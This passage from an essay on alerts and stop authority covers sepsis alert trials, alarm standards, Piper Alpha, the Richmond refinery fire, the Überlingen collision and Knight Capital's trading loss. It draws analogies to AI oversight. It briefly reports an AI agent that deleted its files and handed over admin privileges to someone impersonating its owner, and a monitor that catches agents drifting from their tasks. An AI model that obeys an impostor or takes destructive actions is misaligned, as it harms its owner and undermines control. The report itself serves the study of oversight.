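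This result is consistent with the idea that early detection combined with a prepared response saves lives. But the hospitals' starting dates weren't randomly assigned, so other improvements at the hospitals could explain some of the difference. The study also can't separate the effects of the software, the remote nurses and the teams.

The best evidence against the simple thesis comes from sepsis, the body's life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* describes the plan for SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in 45 hospital wards. The alert started hidden on every ward. The researchers then switched it on in five more wards every two months, in random order, until all of them had it. The alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the patient's doctors. A nurse and a doctor had to acknowledge it, but it did not bring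 in a new team or give anyone new powers.

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Hospitalized Ward Patients* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024) reported results for 60,055 patients at five Saudi hospitals. The relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 with the alert on (0.77 to 0.93). Staff were more likely to give fluids and to order a blood test for lactate, which signals that tissues are short of oxygen. But emergency calls for cardiac arrest and new kidney dialysis also became more common.

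In a stepped-wedge trial, anything else that changes over time can bias the results, because more wards have the alert in the later months. SCREEN ran through the first part of the COVID-19 pandemic, and *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* notes that some wards switched to treating COVID patients. The researchers adjusted for the period, but such adjustments are never perfect.

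If the result is right, an alert can save lives without any new authority to act on it. The doctors who received the alerts already had the authority to order tests, fluids and antibiotics, but had lacked an early enough reason to do so. SCREEN is therefore evidence against the claim that a hospital must set up a special response before alerts are worth having. It doesn't show what happens when an alert reaches someone without the authority to act. Its result is also compatible with that of Bailey and colleagues, whose interval for deaths (0.83 to 1.34) just includes a reduction as large as SCREEN's.

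### Separating the alert from the response

| Study | Who received the alert | What differed between the groups | Relative effect, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hillman and colleagues | No new alert | Training, calling criteria and a team that staff could call | No detectable difference in arrests, deaths and intensive care |
| Bailey and colleagues | Charge nurses | The alert | Deaths 1.05 (0.83–1.34) |
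| Kollef and colleagues | Response team | The alert and the visit it prompted | Deaths 0.95 (0.51–1.76), as odds |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | Treating clinicians | The alert | Worse injury, dialysis or death 1.02 (0.93–1.13) |
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, then response teams | The alert, the nurses' review and the team's response | Deaths 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
| Arabi and colleagues, 2024 | Nurses and doctors | The alert and a duty to acknowledge it | Deaths 0.85 (0.77–0.93) |

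Bailey, the 2021 kidney trial and SCREEN each hid the alert from one group, so they isolate the effect of the alert, given whatever response the hospital already had. To isolate the effect of the response, researchers would have to send the same alerts for all patients and randomly choose which ones a team must answer. None of these studies did that. The closest available comparison is between the two St Louis trials, which used the same software in the same hospital, but they took place two years apart and the second was small.

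The ideal experiment would have four groups: no alert and no special response, the alert alone, the response alone, and both. It could show whether the alert and response together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects, which is the central question in the dispute over detection and authority. Even this experiment would not include staff who received an alert but were forbidden to act on it. No hospital would run a trial that did, so there is no direct hospital evidence on the extreme case in which q is zero.

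These problems carry over into reviews of the literature. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients* (2026), a systematic review, covers 17 studies of screening by staff without automatic alerts. In 11 of them, the hospital introduced screening alongside another change, such as a new treatment protocol, so either could explain any benefit. Accounts of the evidence on response teams themselves have shifted. *Automated documentation of vital parameters in wards using portable stations* (2022) cites meta-analyses that found low-quality evidence of little or no effect on deaths. *Exploring modifications to rapid response systems in Norwegian hospital units* (2025) describes increasing evidence that the teams reduce deaths and cardiac arrests, but adds that nobody yet knows which form of team works best.

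On balance, the trials make it likely that alerts can reduce deaths when the people who receive them can act and have an effective treatment to give. The trials provide much weaker evidence that a dedicated response team is necessary.

### No alarm without an action

Process plants address this problem with standards such as ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, both titled *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries*. They reserve the word "alarm" for a signal of an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Signals that require no response can be logged or displayed, but they should not sound.

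Engineers apply the rule in a review called rationalisation. For each proposed alarm, they write down the likely cause, what will happen if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. That time has to fit within the process safety time. If they can't name an action, or the operator couldn't finish it in time, they have to redesign the alarm, remove it or leave the job to an automatic shutdown.

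The first kidney alert, which linked to guidelines, would probably have failed this review. An AI developer's alarm would probably fail too if it reaches an analyst at night and the only listed action is to inform an executive who may not answer for hours. Applying the rule reveals a gap in authority before the alarm goes into service, though it doesn't settle who should have that authority.

Its other purpose is to limit the number of alarms. The standards treat ten or more alarms in ten minutes for one operator as an alarm flood, in which the operator can no longer deal properly with each one. The usual target for normal operation is about one alarm every ten minutes.

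HSE's *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* (1997) reports that two operators at the Welsh refinery faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion on 24 July 1994, or one every 2.4 seconds. The operators had the authority to act but lacked time to work out which alarms mattered, and more detection of the same kind would have made that harder.

A flood of alerts overwhelms people within minutes, while alert fatigue develops more slowly, as people who receive many unhelpful alerts stop paying attention to them. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker et al., 2017) measured alert fatigue among primary-care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician would accept a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. So q, the chance of a response,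 depends on how many alarms a monitor raises. Lowering the alert threshold to catch more incidents may lead staff to respond to fewer of them.

Bailey and colleagues openly made this trade-off by setting their software's threshold so that each ward would get one or two alerts a day, which they thought nurses could manage. At that setting, the software missed 59% of the patients who later went to intensive care, and 85% of the patients it flagged never went. At Kaiser Permanente, remote nurses handle the alerts first so that the hospital's team sees fewer false alarms, but this adds a step before anyone reaches the patient.

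A better detector makes the trade-off less severe. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compared six scores on 362,926 patient encounters. At their high-risk thresholds, the best score gave a median of 11 hours' warning and a widely sold competitor gave one hour. NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer, gave eight hours, and at least 20% more of its alerts were correct than the competitor's. Earlier research suggests that patients may do better if they reach intensive care within four to six hours of meeting the criteria for deterioration. With an hour's warning, much of the response would come after the patient had become worse, even if the team came as soon as someone called.

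## Who may order a stop, and why people with that power do not use it

Hospital staff in the MERIT trial had a written right to call an emergency team but often did not use it. In some accidents, people saw the danger but had no authority to act on it. These failures look the same from outside, because someone watches and does not intervene, but they need different remedies. An organisation can grant missing authority by writing a rule, while people who already have authority need a reason to use it.

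### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to two other platforms, Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. At about 22:00 on 6 July 1988, gas escaped from a pump on Piper and exploded. Before fleeing, an operator in Piper's control room hit the emergency stop, which shut the wells and ended Piper's own production.

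The three gas lines that linked Piper to other platforms held nearly 2,000 tonnes of gas at high pressure, compared with about 80 tonnes of oil and gas in Piper's own equipment. Piper's crew, like Hugging Face in 2026, could act only on what they controlled. Shortly before 22:20, the managers of the Tartan and Claymore platforms learned of an explosion and a raging fire on Piper. Both kept production going and waited for orders from Aberdeen.

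According to the Loss Prevention Bulletin, the gas line to Tartan burst at about 22:20 and released about three tonnes of gas a second. Another line, operated by Total, burst at about 22:50. That explosion destroyed a rescue boat and killed two of its three crew, along with six men they had just pulled from the sea. The line to Claymore burst at about 23:20. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*, only 61 of the 226 people on Piper survived, and smoke killed 109 of those who died.

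It is hard to say how many of them an earlier stop would have saved. Tartan's manager had almost no time, because the gas line burst within minutes of the news reaching him. Claymore's manager had about an hour before his line burst, but halting production doesn't empty a pressurised pipeline, so even a prompt order might not have prevented the rupture. The delay probably mattered more for the oil, because Piper's export line seems not to have closed properly and pressure from Claymore may have pushed oil back into the fire.

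The two managers each had legal authority over their own platform. Since 1971, British law had required a registered manager to be in charge of every offshore installation. The rule followed the 1965 collapse of the drilling rig Sea Gem, which killed 13 people, and an inquiry that called for an "unquestioned authority" on each rig. But nobody seems to have settled whether a fire on another platform was a reason for the managers to shut down their own, or whether they could do so without asking.

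### Forty people around a leaking pipe

At Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, company policy gave everyone the authority and the responsibility to stop work when an unsafe condition could cause an accident. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015), describes an afternoon when nobody used that authority to shut down a dangerous unit.

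At about 3:50 p.m. on 6 August 2012, an operator found oil dripping from an insulated pipe. The oil was at about 340°C, close to the temperature at which it ignites by itself in air. Staff could not isolate the pipe from the distillation column that fed it, so stopping the leak meant shutting down the whole crude oil unit, which takes hours. The operator's supervisor and the shift leader saw about 40 drips a minute and decided this did not justify a shutdown. They called the refinery's fire department, and at about 5:00 p.m. the shift leader ordered the flow reduced.

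About 40 people gathered at the pipe. Inspectors told them that recent measurements showed the pipe had enough metal to last until 2016. But a section 1.3 metres long had become extremely thin, because its steel contained very little silicon and so corroded much faster. Specialists inside Chevron had recommended checking every section of such pipes, but the refinery had never done this for the pipe that leaked.

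The group guessed that a support had rubbed a hole in the pipe and decided to strip off the insulation to look. Firefighters first pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole, and an apparent puncture in the failed section matches the pole's tip. They then climbed a scaffold and began removing the metal covering by hand. Vapour appeared and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire. They put out the flames and knocked off more insulation with their hoses, by which time the drip had become a spray.

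Managers then ordered a shutdown, but a cloud of hot vapour soon engulfed 19 employees and ignited at 6:33 p.m. All 19 survived, one by walking out through the flames. About 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

Some of those present had recommended shutting the unit down, but none formally invoked the power to stop work. One told investigators that after giving an opinion, "I walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that Chevron could have avoided the rupture by shutting the unit down once staff knew they could not isolate the pipe. Staff had found the leak more than two and a half hours before the rupture.

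Richmond's workers did use their authority in smaller matters, such as a skipped step in a procedure, dangerous weather or missing protective equipment. In those cases the hazard was usually easy to see and a mistaken stop cost little. Shutting down a crude oil unit was far more expensive, so C in the threshold formula was much larger. The evidence was also hidden under insulation, which made p much harder to judge.

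### Refusing work, recommending a shutdown and ordering one

US federal law gives most workers a narrower power than Chevron's policy did. As Perez explains, federal law assigns the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant to "qualified operators". Other employees can refuse work that they reasonably believe would cause death or serious injury, a right the Supreme Court recognised in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). Refusing protects the worker but does not stop the plant. If a Richmond firefighter had refused to climb the scaffold, that firefighter would have been safer, but hot oil would still have been flowing through a dangerously thin pipe.

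After the fire, California had to decide how much more power to give workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* includes a recommendation to let workers stop work they see as unsafe until the employer resolves the matter or the regulator intervenes. California's refinery rule, as Perez describes it, makes employers guarantee two powers. Any employee may recommend shutting a unit down if the process has become dangerous, and the qualified operator who runs that unit may order the shutdown.

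People at Richmond had already recommended a shutdown in 2012, so a right to recommend one would have changed little that day. The operator's right to order one is more useful, because someone close to the hazard shouldn't have to wait for a manager. Yet Chevron's policy had already given the operator that right. The rule makes it a legal guarantee, which may make people more confident about ordering a stop, but they still have to decide to do it.

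Public officials also have powers to stop a plant, but most of these are slower. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, because the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue an order lasting up to 60 days when going to court is impracticable. In the European Union, governments must prohibit a hazardous site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient. These powers are useful when a plant stays dangerous for weeks, but Richmond's staff had less than three hours to act.

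### Pilots who land anyway

In a go-around, pilots break off a landing and climb away to try again. Airline rules generally require one after an unstable approach, in which the aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high at a set point before landing. Crews have the controls and the authority to go around, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches, according to a 2017 report by Blajev and Curtis for the Flight Safety Foundation. Perez cites this as an example of people not using a stop that is available and mandatory.

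The figure measures how often pilots follow the rule. It doesn't show that the other 97% of approaches were about to end in an accident, since a cautious rule also covers many that would have ended safely. But this caution may explain some of the non-compliance. Suppose one unstable approach in 10,000 ends in an accident if the crew continue. A pilot who continues 50 of them has a 99.5% chance of landing safely every time. After those safe landings, the pilot will conclude that the rule is unnecessary, even if it is right.

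Staff at Richmond had learned a similar lesson in April 2010, when a hot jet fuel pipe began to leak and the unit's operators expressed serious safety concerns about keeping the unit running. Managers kept it running for another two days, until the leak became much worse, and then had it shut down and repaired. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board describes this using the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term "normalization of deviance", meaning that people come to accept events that are not supposed to happen.

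### Two accidents on one escalator

In February 2026, riders at Davis station, near Boston, walked past a trapped man, and none of them pressed the stop button, though not all of them were indifferent. Two pulled at him briefly before moving on, and someone called for help after about twenty minutes.

In July the same escalator trapped a second rider, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. Between the two accidents, the transit authority had run a campaign reminding riders to press the emergency buttons. Two accidents can't show that the campaign made the difference, though the contrast Perez draws between them is encouraging. The February accident happened shortly before five in the morning. News reports of the death may also have taught riders about the button, and the people nearby in July may have been quicker to act.

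Publicizing a stop button also brings it to the attention of people who will press it for fun. Washington's transit authority at first did not publicize its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider. London allows anyone to stop an escalator in an emergency and fines people who do so without good reason.

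Letting anyone order a stop is riskier with AI agents, because a stranger can send a command from anywhere. In one case that Perez describes, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to someone who had merely changed their display name to match the owner's. A developer can prevent this by checking identities, but then a bystander may be unable to stop the agent. Perez imagines a child alone in a kitchen with an overheating oven controlled by an AI agent, which the child cannot stop without an account.

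### Why people hold back

People who could stop a machine often also have to keep production going. On the Piper Alpha platform, gas escaped from a pump that operators were bringing back into service because its twin had failed. Without a working pump, they would have had to stop the gas compressors. They did not know that the day shift had removed a safety valve, because they had found the permit for the pump's overhaul but not the one for the valve. Occidental had also decided to keep the platform running during major construction work, although it had originally planned to shut it down.

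The pressure not to stop a job grows once it has started. After a fire at Tosco's Avon refinery in California killed four people in 1999, managers said that workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board replied that a worker who stops a job might have to contradict a supervisor's direct instructions, and that idle contractors and equipment cost the company money. The Board considered good planning before the job a better protection. Tosco's argument also shows how a company can use workers' authority to stop a job to blame them after an accident.

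Fear of blame makes a person wait for stronger evidence than the company should want. Someone who stops a unit by mistake may have to answer for it alone, but shares responsibility for a fire with everyone else who stood by. In the threshold formula, this raises the person's own C and lowers their L, so p has to be higher before stopping seems worthwhile. One Richmond employee questioned the work on the pipe and was told it was an emergency. The employee dropped the matter and later explained, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

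Richmond's managers had evidence of this fear before the fire. In a 2008 survey, 95% of operators and mechanics wanted to be able to stop anyone's unsafe work at any time, but only 68% said they would do it. Between 2008 and 2010, the share who thought that stopping work could get people into trouble rose from 7% to 12%. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in 60.

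The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also reports a significant fall, from 77% to 64%, in the share of managers and engineers who would stop any unsafe work. This result is weaker than it sounds because only 47 of them answered in 2008, and an ordinary comparison of the two percentages suggests that chance would produce such a difference about one time in nine. The result was still a warning, but no regulator required the refinery to make worthwhile improvements in response to the surveys.

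Workers elsewhere report similar hesitation. A 2010 study by the consultancy RAD Group found that 2,600 people, mainly in oil and gas services, intervened in 39% of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted they could stop the work effectively.

People also feel less personally responsible in a group. If each of the 40 people at the Richmond pipe had independently had a one in ten chance of calling a halt, the chance that nobody would do so would have been only about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). Their silence therefore suggests that they weren't deciding independently. The Board suspects groupthink, in which people adopt what the group seems to believe instead of giving their own opinion. Some may also have sincerely thought the work was safe.

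A crowd doesn't always prevent people from acting. Perez cites Philpot and colleagues' study of security camera footage, in which at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts. But a fight is easy to recognise, and a bystander can intervene without knowing how to operate a machine. At Davis station, even the riders who tried to help did not think of the button, or did not trust themselves to use it.

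Doubt about the evidence can be reasonable. Richmond's inspectors gave honest but mistaken reassurance, and colleagues without their training had little basis for disputing it. Doubt may be harder to resolve when an AI agent drifts from its task in small, sensible-looking steps, because no single step would justify a stop. In one study that Perez cites, an automatic monitor caught about 95% of such violations, on average almost four steps ahead. A person watching the agent would still need to know that several small departures together were enough reason to act.

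Rare use adds to these problems. Perez reviews research finding that human supervisors of automated systems become less attentive when they seldom have to do anything. Someone who has never ordered a stop may also not know how colleagues will react or exactly what the stop will do.

### What makes people more likely to act

The best evidence on how to get people to use this authority more often comes from the MERIT trial. Its hospitals with new emergency teams introduced the teams, training and written criteria at the same time, so the trial can't show which of the three led staff to make more emergency calls.

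After the Richmond fire, Chevron wrote rules that depend less on individual courage. When someone finds a potentially dangerous leak, staff must clear the area of people who are not needed. Operators, inspectors, engineers and managers then meet at a safe distance and work through a checklist that covers the likely cause of the leak, the history of the pipe and whether the fluid is hot enough to ignite by itself. In listed situations, they must shut the unit down.

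The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considers a procedure with mandatory shutdown criteria more reliable than stop-work authority, which becomes an option only when other protections have failed and people are already under stress. It says that Chevron's new rules would require a shutdown for a leak like the one in 2012. But staff may not follow those rules, just as pilots usually disregard the mandatory criteria for a go-around (abandoning a landing).

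The difference may lie in how people apply the criteria. At Chevron, people with different kinds of knowledge are supposed to check a leak against the list together, away from the pipe. In a cockpit, a small crew already committed to landing has to reverse its own plan quickly. The aviation industry has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, according to Perez.

There is less evidence that protecting workers from reprisal makes them more likely to use their authority to stop work. The Richmond and RAD Group surveys show that workers expect trouble or anger if they stop work, but neither tested whether workers stop work more often once that fear is gone. A legal right may deter an employer from punishing someone who stops work, but it probably does less to prevent colleagues from being irritated.

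Another approach is to make the stop less drastic, so that people need less evidence to use it. Escalators can have a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brings the steps to rest gradually over about a metre and a half so that riders don't pitch forward. At Richmond, the shift leader did try a mild intervention first and had the flow reduced about 70 minutes after the leak was found. The pipe still burst, because preventing that required a shutdown, which staff were reluctant to order.

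## Automatic stops and rollbacks in plants, aircraft, markets and software

An automatic stop avoids the hesitation that kept Richmond's staff from ordering a shutdown. But if people choose the wrong trigger or response, they may not find out until the stop operates.

### How a chemical plant shuts itself down

Many hazardous plants have a safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, controllers and valves used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. In a reactor where two liquids combine and give off heat, for example, the reaction speeds up if the mixture gets too hot, and then produces heat even faster.

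The system begins with temperature sensors. Engineers often install three and have the system act when any two read too high. If each sensor has a 1% chance of failing when it is needed, a single sensor will miss one dangerous event in 100, while at least two of the three will fail together about three times in 10,000. By the same arithmetic, requiring two high readings also reduces false trips. Both calculations assume that the sensors fail independently, but sludge can coat all three and make them fail together.

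A dedicated computer, called the logic solver, compares the readings with the limit. When two readings are too high, it cuts the current to a small valve, which releases the compressed air holding the feed valve open. A spring then closes the feed valve. Because the spring needs neither current nor air, a power cut or a burst air hose also shuts off the feed. This design occasionally stops the feed when nothing is wrong with the reactor. The feed normally stays off until someone resets the system by hand, so the reactor can't start up again just because the temperature has dipped below the limit.

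Engineers rate these functions by how often they would fail when needed. The lowest of the four levels allows between one failure in 10 and one in 100, and the third allows between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. British guidance credits an alarm and a human operator with no better than one failure in 10, so even an automatic stop at the lowest level should be more reliable than a person responding to an alarm.

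A fault in the plant's ordinary control system, which also measures temperature and adjusts the feed, is a common reason for needing the emergency stop. Using that system for emergency stops too would be cheaper, but the same fault could then disable the stop. Suppose the controls fail dangerously once in ten years and a separate safety system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, both systems will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If only 5% of control failures also disable the safety system, for instance through a shared sensor, both will fail together about once in 170 years.

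Independent equipment can still fail through neglect. At Buncefield, the fuel-level gauge stuck, and a separate switch should have stopped the flow. Investigators found that the switch could not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the operating position. Independent equipment is also vulnerable if intruders can reach it over a network. In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to tamper with the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia.

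### Why the order of a shutdown matters

In the reactor, the safe state is "feed off, cooling on, stirrer running". If someone cut power to everything, the liquids already in the vessel would go on reacting with nothing to remove the heat. Other equipment needs different shutdown procedures. In a furnace, operators shut off the fuel but leave the fans running to clear unburnt gas. In a long pipeline, they close valves slowly, because liquid that stops suddenly can send a damaging pressure wave down the pipe.

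Perez calls this a sequenced shutdown. The clearest example is a nuclear reactor, which still produces about 7% of its full heat just after the chain reaction stops and so still needs cooling. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shut down automatically when the earthquake struck in March 2011, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and three cores melted.

Each false trip interrupts production and takes the plant through a shutdown and a restart, when temperatures and pressures change quickly and staff do unfamiliar work. A very sensitive trigger can therefore make a plant more dangerous.

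### Two conflicting instructions over Lake Constance

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks the radio signals of nearby aircraft. It first warns the crew about traffic. If the other aircraft keeps converging, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or change vertical speed, which the pilots have to carry out themselves. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

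On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the federal accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute.

| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
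| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; the Tupolev is already starting down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend and places the other aircraft on the wrong side |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", which the controller does not take in |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

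The Tupolev crew had some reason to obey the controller. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, and the BFU found the international rules incomplete and partly contradictory. The controller had no display of the TCAS instructions to the crews. He was working two positions alone while a colleague rested, and he did not know that maintenance had switched off his visual conflict warning.

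A controller in Karlsruhe did see the danger, because his own warning system alerted him about two minutes before the collision. But the aircraft were under Zurich's control, and he could not get through to Zurich by telephone.

### The rule on precedence

Guidance on this kind of conflict already existed. ICAO (2002), the UN civil aviation agency, reminded governments that under its 1997 training objectives, pilots should follow the advisory if a controller's instruction contradicted it. Crews with a different manual might never have learned this.

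There had also been a close call in January 2001, when a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 continued a descent that a controller had ordered, although its collision-avoidance system had issued an advisory to climb. The other aircraft, a DC-10, was following its own advisory to descend. According to Fullbrook (2002), the two came within 10 metres of each other. The Japanese investigators, who wanted advisories to take precedence over controllers' instructions, published their report eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

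ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) explains why pilots should follow the advisory over a controller's instruction. The controller may not know about the advisory and may unknowingly order the opposite. The two aircraft's advisories also depend on each other, so a crew that does the opposite of its advisory can fly into an aircraft that is following its own. The aviation news site FlightGlobal adds that a controller's radar updates more slowly and is less accurate than the equipment on board.

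ICAO strengthened its procedures in 2003. The CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now in force in Britain, requires pilots to follow an advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". It also specifies when the controller becomes responsible again for keeping the affected aircraft apart, so everyone involved can know who is in charge at each moment.

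Pilots need not follow an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense*, warnings of a stall, wind shear or approaching ground take precedence over collision-avoidance advisories. ICAO's *Operation of ACAS Equipment* (2003) also preserves the captain's "best judgement and full authority". These exceptions are sensible because no rule can cover every danger, but they give pilots a reason to hesitate.

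Many pilots still do not fly the advisory correctly. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used radar data from busy European airspace to examine 1,176 advisories. They report in a shorter article that pilots were following only 38% of them after eight seconds. FlightGlobal reports that pilots did not follow nearly 24% of the advisories and flew in the opposite direction in 33% of cases.

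These figures probably overstate disobedience. The standard model allows a pilot five seconds to react and about three more for a level aircraft to reach the required rate of descent. An aircraft that was climbing quickly when the advisory sounded may still be climbing eight seconds later, even if its pilot responded correctly. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, found that compliance was markedly better after 12 seconds, but pilots were still flying almost a third of advisories incorrectly. The study did not examine why.

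The researchers also found that aircraft passed each other at a greater vertical distance when crews followed the advisory. Airbus offers a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and the flight director, the display that guides pilots when they fly by hand. Airbus says this helps crews follow advisories, but as the manufacturer it has a commercial interest in that claim.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

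In a stock market, a faulty program can do great damage before anyone understands the fault. Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. It lost more than $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

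Knight's order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Its servers still held an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the counter that signaled to Power Peg when an order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012 engineers wrote new code that reused Power Peg's old activation flag. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the last. No second person checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

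At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems began sending staff automatic e-mails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

Before the market opened, Knight had also received customers' orders meant for the opening auction. Orders that carried the reused flag and went to the eighth server activated Power Peg, which sent out smaller orders continuously. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders had already been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS.

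Senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in one of the firm's accounts as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring tool did not show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing linked that limit to SMARS, the firm's router. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff in a serious incident. The technology team therefore looked for the fault while the router kept trading.

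In one attempted repair, they rolled back the new code on the seven servers where it was working properly. Suspecting the latest change is usually sound, but here the earlier version contained Power Peg. Further customer orders coming into SMARS carried the flag that activated it, so all eight servers could now make the same error.

Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades in 397 million shares. The loss averaged about $10 million a minute, though Knight realised the loss later, when it disposed of the shares. If someone had disconnected the router at the opening, customers would have had to wait or trade elsewhere, but Knight would have avoided most of the loss.

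This was partly a failure of detection, because nobody recognized the e-mails as a warning. The SEC thinks that monitoring them could have prevented the whole event. At 9:30, senior people could see that something was badly wrong, but they had no rule requiring them to disconnect the system before diagnosing the problem.

### What the market-access rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule to address this danger. Since July 2011, its market-access rule had required brokers to have controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them each year.

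Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They confirmed that existing controls worked but did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether other systems could send bad orders.

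A limit connected to the router would have stopped it quickly. Knight's unwanted positions grew to about $6.65 billion. At their average rate of growth, they would have reached a $2 million limit in about one second and a limit a hundred times higher within a minute and a half. Engineers might hesitate to let a $2 million limit stop the router, because the account also held positions from ordinary business and the limit might have stopped healthy trading. But the firm already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

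Knight paid $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC also said in its order that a firm with Knight's market access needed to give its technical staff clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An automatic limit covers errors that show up as large positions, and staff need authority to deal with other errors.

### Trading halts that investors can see coming

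Exchanges also have automatic stops for the whole market. In the United States, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 13% fall halts trading again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The pause is meant to give investors time to check information and find buyers.

The 7% threshold halted trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The index did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. The halts did not prevent further losses, and on 16 March the index closed 12% down.

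China introduced a similar mechanism on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in its CSI 300 index paused trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended the day's trading. The index passed both thresholds on the first day. It did so again on 7 January, and the market closed after less than 15 minutes of trading. The regulator suspended the mechanism that evening.

The suspected cause is the "magnet effect". Investors who expect a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to sell later, which pushes the price towards the threshold. China's regulator said this had happened. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how the effect can arise among rational traders. In the model, a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and the market more likely to reach it.

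A model can show that the effect is possible, but not how large it was in Shanghai. Chinese investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. The American halts of 2020 are also a poor test, because three of the four came within minutes of the opening. Prices had fallen on overnight news, which left traders little time to rush to sell before the threshold was reached.

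The distance between the thresholds may explain part of the contrast. After the first Chinese halt, the market had to fall only another 2.1% to close for the day, while in March 2020 the American market had to fall another 6.5% to reach the next halt. US thresholds were also close together on 27 October 1997, when they were set in points of the Dow Jones index and amounted to falls of about 4.5% and 7%. When trading resumed after the first halt, the index reached the second threshold in about 25 minutes and the market closed early. Three days on two markets are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest leaving a wide gap between the thresholds for a pause and a full closure.

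People may change their behaviour when they know what triggers an automatic stop, and so may any system that can learn about the trigger. A chemical reactor, by contrast, does not heat up faster because it is near the temperature at which it is set to shut down.

### Staged release and the CrowdStrike update

Software companies often release a change in stages so that a faulty version can be stopped before it reaches most users. They install the new version on perhaps 1% of machines and compare crashes, errors and response times there with those on the remaining machines. An automatic process extends the release if the figures stay normal, but halts it and restores the old version if they pass a limit.

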